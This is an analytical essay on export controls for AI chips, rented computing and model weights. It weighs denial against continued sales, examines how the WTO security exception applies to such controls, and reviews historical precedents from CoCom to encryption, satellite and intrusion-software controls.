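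Scholars disagree about how long a hub lasts. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other countries filled the gaps in the network. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, though they accept that networks may change eventually. They also exclude from their argument commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure.

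By this reasoning, the few companies that make advanced lithography machines and the few factories that make advanced chips give governments chokepoints. Once a chip is resold, its original seller learns little about how it is used. Companies that rent out computing or host models can monitor use and cut off access, while a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up both abilities.

### Deny the technology or keep selling it?

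People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what a control will do over ten years. Supporters of denial want to slow a rival during the period when being ahead matters most. US controls at the height of the Cold War were likewise meant to secure "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union, according to a Phenomenal World (2023) article on a history of export controls by Mario Daniels and John Krige.

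Whether a delay is useful depends on how quickly a rival can turn what it buys into military strength. MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* argues that even in wartime, a state can keep selling a product to its enemy if the enemy would need longer to get military value from it than the war will last. This test is reasonable, but it relies on a correct forecast of the war's length. Britain wrongly expected the First World War to be short and at first let companies export cotton, jute and steel to Germany. According to *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, its initial export restrictions covered only 20 per cent of the goods it eventually banned.

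The dispute over AI chips depends on a similar forecast. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Ben Thompson, a technology analyst. Amodei favours strong controls because he predicts that extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027. Thompson doubts that the controls will work if progress takes a decade or more, since China could use the time to develop its own chip manufacturing.

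Both sides could be right about the effects of a ban. Suppose it puts the rival two years behind for the next five years, but leads it to build a competitive chip industry in year ten instead of year fifteen. If the decisive advances come in year three, the ban protects the lead when it is most valuable. If they come in year twelve, the rival already has its own chips, and the country that imposed the ban has lost both the market and its leverage.

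Denying a rival a product works only if the rival cannot easily replace it and the decisive period comes before the rival's own industry catches up. The leading country also has to use that time well, for example by strengthening its defences.

A control may also have to be thorough. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, modelled what happens when one country damages another's ability to produce. For semiconductors, they found that partial damage to foreign production would lower US real income, while comprehensive damage would raise it by moving production and improving the prices at which the United States trades. This suggests that a partial control on chipmaking equipment may cost more than the lost sales. Their result covers only income, so such a control could still be worthwhile on military grounds. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security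 adviser, similarly said in a passage quoted in their slides that controls needed to be "robust, durable, and comprehensive".

Supporters of continued sales argue that customers who can buy the best chips have less reason to develop their own, and that their payments fund the seller's next generation of chips. There is some evidence that controls prompt investment. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 US rule on dual-use goods increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent compared with similar firms outside the rule.

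In the break-even formula, however, *d* covers only investment that the ban causes. A government that has already decided to become self-sufficient will subsidise its own chipmakers whether or not it can buy foreign chips. Continued sales might still slow that effort by taking customers from those chipmakers, but the effect would be smaller. Similarly, the seller's profits help its country only if they pay for research that the seller would not otherwise have done. A company with more orders than it can fill may not need the extra money.

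The supplier also has to be able to use the buyer's dependence. A buyer that has stockpiled chips can keep running them for years after the supplier stops selling, so a cutoff would mostly limit its growth. A customer that rents computing power or uses a hosted model has no such reserve. Someone who believes in keeping rivals dependent should therefore prefer renting them computing power to selling them chips, as long as the operator can detect dangerous uses. The case for dependence is weakest for published model weights, because nobody can recall them.

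The arguments for export controls and for selling both depend on the technology being hard to replace. If China can easily make an equivalent chip, refusing to sell will not slow it down much and selling will not make it dependent. If it can't, both policies have some benefit, and the choice depends mostly on when the decisive advances in AI will come and how much China would invest in its own chips anyway.

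### A control by one supplier or by all of them

A country that acts alone usually faces a high *s*, because the buyer can turn to suppliers elsewhere. Those suppliers also gain the profit the country gives up, which they can spend on catching up. In Alekseev and Lin's calibration, US export policy has a slightly smaller effect on the military balance than Chinese export policy when each country acts alone. When allies enforce the same policy, the US effect is three times the Chinese one. Smuggling through third countries cuts these effects by more than half.

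Leverage depends even more on getting every supplier to take part. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger) finds that a country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input. A buyer with even one good alternative can resist many threats. A country can therefore make itself much safer by diversifying its sources of a few key inputs, while keeping most of its trade. But when many countries try to reduce their dependence without coordinating, they fragment the world economy more than is good for them.

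Suppose a chip does $60,000 of harm, its seller earns a $20,000 margin, and a ban induces no investment. If one country bans the chip and the buyer replaces 80 per cent of its purchases, the ban prevents only $12,000 of harm per chip, which is less than the lost margin. If all suppliers join and the buyer can replace only 20 per cent, the ban prevents $48,000 of harm per chip and is clearly worthwhile. Getting every supplier to join is difficult, however, because the benefits and costs fall on different countries.

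Suppose one of those suppliers is in an allied country that would bear only a quarter of the harm. Selling the chip costs that country $15,000 in security but earns it $20,000, so it would rather stay out of the coalition and make the sales the others refuse. The coalition has to change the country's incentives, perhaps by sharing the losses or by threatening its access to something else. The American exemption for lithography machines that an ally already controls is a mild incentive of this kind.

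A joint ban that leaves a buyer with no foreign supplier gives it a strong reason to build a domestic industry. If this raises *d* from zero to $30,000 in the example, the ban prevents $48,000 of harm per chip but costs $50,000, so it is no longer worthwhile.

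## Does international trade law allow these controls?

A government that considers an export control worthwhile may already have promised other countries not to impose one. The main promises about trade in goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States, China and Taiwan all belong to the WTO.

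Article XI of the GATT forbids members from banning or restricting exports to one another, whether through quotas, licences or other means. A licensing system can break this rule even if officials eventually approve the applications. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan had broken the rule by taking up to three months to license semiconductor exports. Article XI allows export taxes, but Article I requires a member to give all the others the same terms, so a tax on sales to China alone would still be a problem.

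US chip controls require licences and single out China, so on their face they break both articles. The legal argument is therefore mostly about the security exception in Article XXI. Paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action

- relates to nuclear materials;
- relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment"; or
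- happens "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

If the words "which it considers" apply to everything that follows them, a government wins its case just by invoking the exception.

### The Russian transit case

No WTO panel ruled on the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, until 2019, in Russia: Traffic in Transit (DS512). After relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia required Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic to detour through Belarus, and it banned some goods from transit altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that the panel could not review the restrictions because Russia had invoked Article XXI. It did not try to show that they complied with the GATT.

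The United States, a third party to the dispute, also argued that panels could not review such decisions. China accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but urged "extreme caution", according to *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025).

The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) rejected Russia's argument. The panel accepted that the grammar allowed Russia's reading, but reasoned that under that reading the three listed circumstances would limit nothing. It also consulted the negotiating record from 1947, in which the American delegate said that countries needed "some latitude" for security measures, but not so much that they could disguise commercial measures as security measures. The delegate also assured Australia that the article would not be exempt from dispute settlement.

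The panel then worked through what amounts to five questions:

1. *Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?* A panel decides this for itself. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Political and economic quarrels don't count unless they raise military or public-order concerns. Russia met this condition, since the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions.
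2. *Did the government act during the emergency?* A panel checks the dates. Russia had introduced its restrictions between November 2014 and July 2016, while the emergency continued.
3. *Which essential security interests were at stake?* The government generally defines these, but must do so in good faith. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific it has to be. Russia said very little, and the panel found even that "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war.
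4. *Could the action plausibly protect those interests?* A panel rejects the defence only if the action is so remote from the emergency that the connection is implausible.
5. *Was the action necessary?* The government decides this alone, and a panel does not ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

Russia won the case. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) reasonably called the plausibility test a "relatively lax standard". Once a government has shown that an emergency existed, it has little left to prove, so cases under this clause will usually depend on whether there was an emergency.

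### Steel, aluminium and the American response

In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. As *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) recounts, the United States argued that the phrase "which it considers" in the security exception applied to the whole provision and that panels could not review its decision. It also argued that worldwide excess steelmaking capacity was an emergency, and submitted OECD and G7 statements as evidence of international concern.

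In December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States in all four cases. The WTO (2022) report on China's complaint concludes that the evidence did not establish an emergency in international relations, and recommends that the United States bring the duties into line with the GATT. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022) raises the question of how the analysis would have gone if the United States had named a different emergency. For chips, it could name military rivalry with China, which fits the 2019 definition much better than a glut of steel does.

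In another complaint, Hong Kong challenged a US rule on marking the origin of its goods, and the panel seemed to set a stricter test. It acknowledged American concern about human rights in Hong Kong, but looked for a "breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states".

The United States appealed. In January 2023 its ambassador, María Pagán, told a meeting of WTO members that it would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels", according to the US Trade Representative's *Statements by the United States* (2023). She objected that the panels would let a country act only when it was too late, and that they disregarded deterrence and preparation.

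This objection has some force for AI chips. A control meant to limit an army's computing power in a war has to start years before the war, while the army is still buying its chips. But the objection is stronger against the "near-breakdown" standard than against the 2019 test, which already covers latent conflict and heightened tension.

### Applying the exception to AI chips

To use the emergency clause, the United States would probably cite China's military build-up and the risk of a war over Taiwan. China would reply that the two countries are not fighting and trade heavily with each other. It could also cite President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks.

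The timing could matter because a panel must decide whether each measure was taken during an emergency, and the remote-access rule took effect only two months after the visit. However, the 2019 panel found an emergency even though some trade continued across parts of the Ukrainian border. A panel that followed the 2019 definition could reasonably decide either way on US–China relations, while one that required a near-breakdown in relations would probably reject the American defence.

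If the United States did establish an emergency, it would have a good chance on the remaining questions. The steel duties protected American producers from competition, which made the security argument look like a pretext, whereas chip controls reduce American producers' sales. China could still argue that the real aim is to hold back a commercial rival. Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022) described the rules as "aimed at kneecapping China's semiconductor industry". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his side had taken security-related export controls "off the table" in the September trade talks. This helps the American case, because an offer to relax them in return for, say, soybean purchases would have suggested that their purpose was commercial.

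The emergency would not have to involve the country that loses the trade. Russia had no conflict with Kazakhstan, but its restrictions also hurt buyers there. By the same reasoning, the United States could defend its licence requirements for Malaysia or Brazil by plausibly arguing that chips sent there may end up in China.

The clause on supplying a military establishment does not require an emergency, but it is largely untested. *The national security exception at the WTO*, a study of the case law, reports that WTO members have invoked Article XXI only for emergencies. Selling chips to a distributor that is buying for the PLA clearly fits the clause, but it is harder to say whether selling them to an ordinary Chinese technology company does.

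On a narrow reading, the purpose of each sale matters. A video platform buys chips to rank videos, so refusing the sale has nothing to do with military supply, even if the army could have used the same chips. A broad reading relies on the word "indirectly", which the drafters added in August 1947. The PLA has sought tools built on DeepSeek's models, so on this reading a chip sold to DeepSeek could indirectly supply the army. Some supporters of controls go further back in the supply chain, to chipmaking machines, which *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) calls critical to China's military ambitions.

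The action must also be one "relating to" military supply. The 2019 panel noted that the WTO's Appellate Body had interpreted the same phrase elsewhere in the GATT to require a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". The United States could argue that a country-wide licence requirement meets this test because officials often cannot tell military customers from civilian ones. But this argument has no obvious limit. Nearly half of world trade is in dual-use categories, and if the clause covered everything an army might use, governments could restrict all of that trade in peacetime.

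The narrow reading therefore seems better, and it fits the phrase "for the purpose of" more naturally. It would allow Entity List restrictions on military suppliers and end-use controls on military projects. Controls on exports to all of China would probably have to rely on the emergency clause.

### China's complaint against the chip controls

China began WTO case DS615 against the controls on 12 December 2022. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's claims. Besides Articles I and XI of the GATT, China cited Article X, on publishing trade rules and administering them fairly, and agreements on investment measures, intellectual property and services. The duty to publish arguably doesn't cover is-informed letters, even though they are private, because it applies to rules of general application and each letter is addressed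 to one company.

The case has made little progress. China asked for consultations, the first stage of a dispute, and can request a panel if they fail. USTR's page still lists the case as pending, and its latest entries are American replies in February 2023 to Taiwan and Russia, which had asked to join the talks. Taiwan's request cited its 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue. In its reply, USTR reserved the American position on national security.

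China has not explained why it stopped there, but it has at least two possible reasons. The United States could block a ruling by appealing it, and a ruling that narrowed the exception could be used against China's own controls on rare earths. China still brings other cases to the WTO. In June 2026 it obtained a panel to examine Indian tariffs on technology goods and incentives for solar products, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States that same month of abusing export controls "in the name of national security", but the ministry did so at a press briefing rather than at the WTO.

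### Rented computing, hosted models and weights

Article XI covers only goods, and no product crosses a border when someone abroad rents computing or uses a hosted model. Both look like services under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers supply from one member's territory into another's. In 2004, a WTO panel in a case about online gambling accepted that this includes supply over the internet, but there does not seem to be a ruling on rented AI computing or hosted models.

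Classifying AI models as services would give foreign customers little protection. The GATS has no general ban on export restrictions, and its main obligations protect foreign suppliers rather than customers, often only in sectors that a member has chosen to open. For example, the US order of June 2026 cut non-US users off from Anthropic's leading models but did not put any foreign supplier at a disadvantage. The users' governments would therefore have struggled to find a GATS obligation that the order broke. China's only GATS claim in the chip case, under Article VI, concerns how a government administers its rules.

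A Malaysian data-centre operator is a foreign supplier, so Malaysia could argue that the United States treats its operators worse than Japan's. But the American rules work by restricting chips, so Malaysia would probably find it easier to challenge them under the GATT.

If a restriction broke the GATS, Article XIV *bis* provides a security exception with the same emergency clause. Its military clause covers services supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". Renting supercomputer time to the PLA unit that wanted 10 million core-hours would clearly be covered. Renting the same machine to a commercial AI developer raises the same question as selling that developer a chip. But because operators can cut off individual customers, a government can target a rule at military users. Such a rule would be more closely related to military supply than a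 ban on a whole country. Unlike the GATT article, Article XIV *bis* requires members to inform a WTO council of measures taken under it "to the fullest extent possible".

Model weights are harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded file is a good or a service. Their moratorium on e-commerce duties has also lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The classification would mainly affect which obligation a security control might break, since the security exceptions for goods and services are so similar.

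### Why a ruling may never become binding

A panel report becomes binding when WTO members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless one side appeals. If the losing government then refuses to comply, the winner can seek permission to retaliate. Russia: Traffic in Transit followed the usual process. A law-journal note on the case, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, records that members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, three weeks after its publication.

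A WTO panel's ruling can't be adopted while it is under appeal, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses can therefore stop the case by appealing. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says such a case "goes into the void" (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). The United States appealed the steel rulings in this way, and could do the same if China won the chip case.

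China could retaliate without WTO permission, but it would risk losing a case itself. It retaliated this way over the steel duties, and a WTO panel later ruled for the United States, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

In June 2026, 130 WTO members proposed filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body for the 98th time. The United States refused, saying the proposal did not address its concerns about the system. In September, it blocked the process for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

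Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration instead. The arrangement includes China, Brazil and the European Union but not the United States, so China cannot use it in the chip case. The allies that the United States persuaded to adopt similar controls are more exposed to a lawsuit. If China challenged Dutch controls on lithography machines, it could get a binding result against the EU, and it could do the same against Japan, which joined the arrangement in 2023.

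Governments still bring cases, including against the United States. Members filed 55 new disputes between the breakdown and October 2026, and WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes another request for a panel in November. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the system works through committees, negotiations and panels even without appeals. A ruling can still strengthen a government's position in negotiations, but it can't force a country to sell chips.

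### Should trade panels judge national security?

Those who want panels to review security claims argue that trade rules would otherwise bind only the governments that chose to obey them. A country that regretted promising to open its steel market could escape the promise by calling steel a security interest. The 2019 panel thought it would be "entirely contrary" to a predictable trading system if a member's obligations depended on its will alone.

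The panel also surveyed past practice up to June 2017 and found that governments had mostly invoked the emergency clause in armed conflicts and acute crises. Because the survey ended before the American steel duties, it offers only limited evidence that governments can judge their own security responsibly without a panel.

Russia and the United States reply that a trade body has neither the competence nor the authority to decide what a country needs for its defence. Pagán warned that members would "move away and apart" if the system did not respect the rules they had agreed. It is hard to tell how serious this danger is. The United States has stayed in the WTO despite losing security cases, and it still joins other countries' disputes as a third party. But it has never had to choose between obeying a security ruling and leaving, because it could block such rulings by appealing to the WTO's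 Appellate Body, which no longer has enough members to hear cases.

The United States has proposed a compromise that its delegate suggested in 1947. A country hurt by a security measure could seek redress for lost trade without asking a panel to decide whether the measure was justified. In the case of chips, the United States could keep its controls, and China could be allowed to withdraw trade concessions worth as much as its losses. A government that stood to lose concessions would have a reason to restrict only the sales it considered most dangerous.

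The compromise would be difficult to apply to AI. A panel would have to estimate what China could have earned with chips it never received, and the United States would have to accept a penalty for refusing to supply a potential enemy. The losing side could also appeal the award, so the remedy depends on a working Appellate Body, which the United States has refused to restore.

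## What did earlier controls on dual-use technology achieve?

Trade law is unlikely to stop a government determined to restrict AI exports, so whether the restrictions work matters more. Western governments have controlled dual-use technology since 1949. Their results range from a partial success against the Soviet Union to an encryption policy that the United States largely abandoned.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

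The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan from 1949 to 1994. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item if the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to be used militarily. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, call it a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

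Exceptions to the controls rose to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. Under one of them, the American firm Bryant Grinder sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of its missiles. Soviet buyers also used front companies. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* describes Richard Mueller, a West German who reportedly had more than 75 firms at one point. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven VAX computers, which they could use to design chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some of it got through.

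The best-known breach began in the early 1980s, when a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB bought advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, the machines could cut smoother propellers, which made submarines quieter. American analysts noticed the improved propellers in 1987. Toshiba had previously refused to sell to the Soviets, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it agreed after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

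Much of the evidence on CoCom's effect comes from Soviet records that a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, passed to French intelligence. The Soviets estimated that about 70 per cent of the Western items they acquired were under some form of export control, but they met only about a third of their requirements each year. Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for technology they obtained illegally. The National Academies' expert panel report *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* concluded in 1987 that controls made acquisition harder and more expensive but rarely prevented it.

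The West kept its lead. The panel judged that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. The Pentagon was more pessimistic about microelectronics. It calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

Neither estimate shows how much of the lead was due to CoCom, because the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it imported. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1975 survey in which 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk disrupting production with an unfamiliar machine.

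ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviets stayed behind more because of their own system. Their explanation is better, but the controls probably helped keep the Soviets behind. Copying a chip from a captured sample is very hard without the factory skills to make it, so the Soviets needed Western production equipment, which was the most useful thing for CoCom to withhold.

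But CoCom's list was hard to keep short. In 1976 a Pentagon task force recommended controlling manufacturing know-how rather than finished products, and argued that even ordinary commercial computers improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Lind and Mastanduno expect today's controls on China to be hard to keep narrow too. A former Biden administration official told them, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard", meaning the range of technologies under control.

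### What the Cold War controls cost

The 1987 panel commissioned the consultant William Finan to estimate what the controls cost the American economy. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the cost at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs for 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of the total, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China only $1.4 billion. The remaining $2 billion was split equally among paperwork, reduced research spending, refused licences and lost profits.

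Most of the loss therefore came from trade with friendly countries. American rules were stricter and more complicated than those of other CoCom members, so a West German factory could avoid trouble by buying a similar product from a Japanese supplier. The panel estimated that as much as half of all non-military manufactured exports needed some type of licence. Officials spent about as long on unimportant items as on critical ones, and an American customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

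Finan called his estimate conservative because it left out long-term effects, sales by foreign firms that used American parts, and small companies that gave up on exporting. But lost sales are a poor measure of what a country loses. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, a report for the US Congress, points out that the workers and factories behind a lost export usually make something else, if less profitably. From studies of other trade policies, he guessed that the economy loses between 5 and 35 per cent of the value of the missing exports. For Finan's $7.3 billion of lost export sales, that would be a loss of roughly $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. Finan also seems to have counted some money twice, since he added lost profits to the lost sales that would have produced them.

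Estimates of the benefits were no firmer. A 1985 study for the Pentagon looked at 79 important cases among about 2,000 licence applications, most of them rejected. It estimated that approving the applications would have saved the Soviets $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year and cost NATO about as much in extra defence spending. The study did not check whether the Soviets could have got the technology elsewhere or made use of it, and the panel could not obtain the data behind it.

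Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, dismissed the panel's report, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, as the work of "largely interested parties" because executives from companies such as Hewlett-Packard had helped to write it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel also included a former defence secretary and a former head of the National Security Agency, and it did not want to abolish controls. In the report, the panel accepted that tightening controls since the late 1970s had been necessary, but warned that the government was now going too far.

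### Computers that outgrew their thresholds

After the Cold War, the United States continued to control exports of fast computers. Sellers needed a licence to export machines to certain countries if their speed exceeded a threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Successive presidents repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary computers reached it.

| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
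|---|---|---|
| Until early 1994 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The first two rows give the official definition of a supercomputer. The other rows give the licence threshold for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Dates from 1999 onwards are those of the president's announcements. Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian threshold doubled about every 15 months. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

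A fixed threshold gets stricter every year because more ordinary products cross it. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a machine that the US government classified as a weapon. Buyers could also link several machines below the threshold into a cluster well above it.

The separate thresholds for military and civilian buyers caused another problem, because exporters had to judge for themselves which kind of buyer they were selling to. In 1996 and 1997 Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without the required licences. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million, and Congress made exporters notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to countries like Russia. The notification rule brought back much of the paperwork that the higher civilian threshold had removed.

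The controls may have delayed some purchases of the fastest machines, which only a few American and Japanese companies made, but they did not keep China out of supercomputing. In November 2010 the Tianhe-1A, designed by China's National University of Defense Technology, became the fastest computer in the world. It used thousands of Intel and Nvidia chips that were on general sale.

### Encryption as a munition

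Until the end of 1996, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence from the State Department to export it. The government usually let companies export software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key used by Netscape's web browser in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

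Foreigners who wanted stronger encryption could get it despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The controls exempted printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

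Two academics challenged the rules in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained publication, because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide for prompt review by a court. But the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

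Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. A judge ruled against him in 1998, holding that source code mostly does things rather than expressing ideas. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, calling code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". But it sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the controls, and said judges could weigh what the code does, and the government's security interests, against the author's right to publish. The two cases established less than people often claim, which matters for later arguments about whether publishing model weights is speech.

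The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and under the Commerce Department's control. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition. In January 2000 it allowed the export of most commercial products of any key length after a technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

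*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) attributes the failure of the controls to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. Congress added to the pressure. As Elwell notes, five House committees reported a bill on encryption exports in 1999. The courts probably mattered less, since the only appeals ruling against the licensing scheme was no longer in force when the government relaxed the controls.

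For some years the controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products sold abroad. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much useful information this let them gather. The policy also left a security weakness that outlasted it. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using it and then break it.

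### Satellites under munitions rules

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes helped review the accident, and US officials suspected that their advice had helped China improve its rockets, and so its missiles. Earlier in the decade the government had been moving commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. Congress reversed this, and from 15 March 1999 the State Department licensed the satellites as munitions.

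The munitions rules, called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), applied to any foreign satellite with at least one listed American part. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without such parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free". The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold one to a Chinese operator, which launched it on a Chinese rocket in 2007.

American manufacturers blamed the rules for a large loss of business, but estimates differ widely. According to one often-quoted estimate, the US share of the satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. According to another, it fell from 83 to 50 per cent over much the same period. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change these shares. European companies were also becoming more competitive, and demand fell after the telecommunications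 boom ended around 2000. The rules surely cost American firms some orders, since foreign buyers asked for satellites without American parts, but market shares alone are not enough to determine how many.

In January 2013 Congress let the president return satellites to Commerce Department control, and most commercial communications satellites moved back in November 2014. Exports to China remained banned. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reports that the US share has returned to about 50 per cent, but attributes the recovery to other policies on commercial space ventures rather than to export controls.

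U.S. satellite export controls achieved their narrow aim of keeping American satellites off Chinese rockets. They were less successful at slowing China's space industry, which was selling complete communications satellites to countries such as Nigeria by 2007.

### A definition that caught defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia, maintain a common control list, but each government decides whether to approve a sale. In December 2013 the members added to the list software for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with "intrusion software". They defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or run outside instructions. They wanted to stop companies such as Hacking Team, in Italy, from selling spyware to repressive governments.

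The new entry also covered the technology for developing intrusion software. But to get a security flaw fixed, researchers often have to write a program that exploits it and send it to the company whose product is at fault. If that company is abroad, sending the program could require an export licence. When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That year Hewlett-Packard, citing the legal complications, withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan held to find and report flaws.

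BIS withdrew its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to correct the control. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They kept the control on software for creating or delivering intrusion software, but narrowed the wording on operating or communicating with it to "command and control". The American version did not take effect until March 2022. Governments that adopted the original control got some use from it. In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company had to seek permission for individual sales outside Europe.

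### Which parts of AI the cases resemble

| Case | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Speed of progress | Agreement among allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom's machine tools and electronics | Mostly in member countries | Low | Moderate for tools, fast for chips | Shared lists, uneven enforcement |
| High-performance computers | Few at the top, many below | Low, but clusters were easy | Very fast | Partial, mainly with Japan |
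| Encryption | Anyone with the mathematics | Very high | Slow, as old methods stayed secure | Weak |
| Satellites | The United States and Europe | Low | Moderate | None on munitions rules |
| Intrusion tools | Many small firms and individuals | High | Fast | Shared list, separate licensing |

CoCom came closest to success because its members made most of the equipment the Soviets wanted and broadly agreed not to sell it, and because the Soviets struggled to make their own. Controls could be ineffective even when a technology was hard to copy or had few suppliers. Satellites are very hard to copy, but European companies already knew how to build them. Only a few companies could make some of the controlled computers, but ordinary computers caught up with them.

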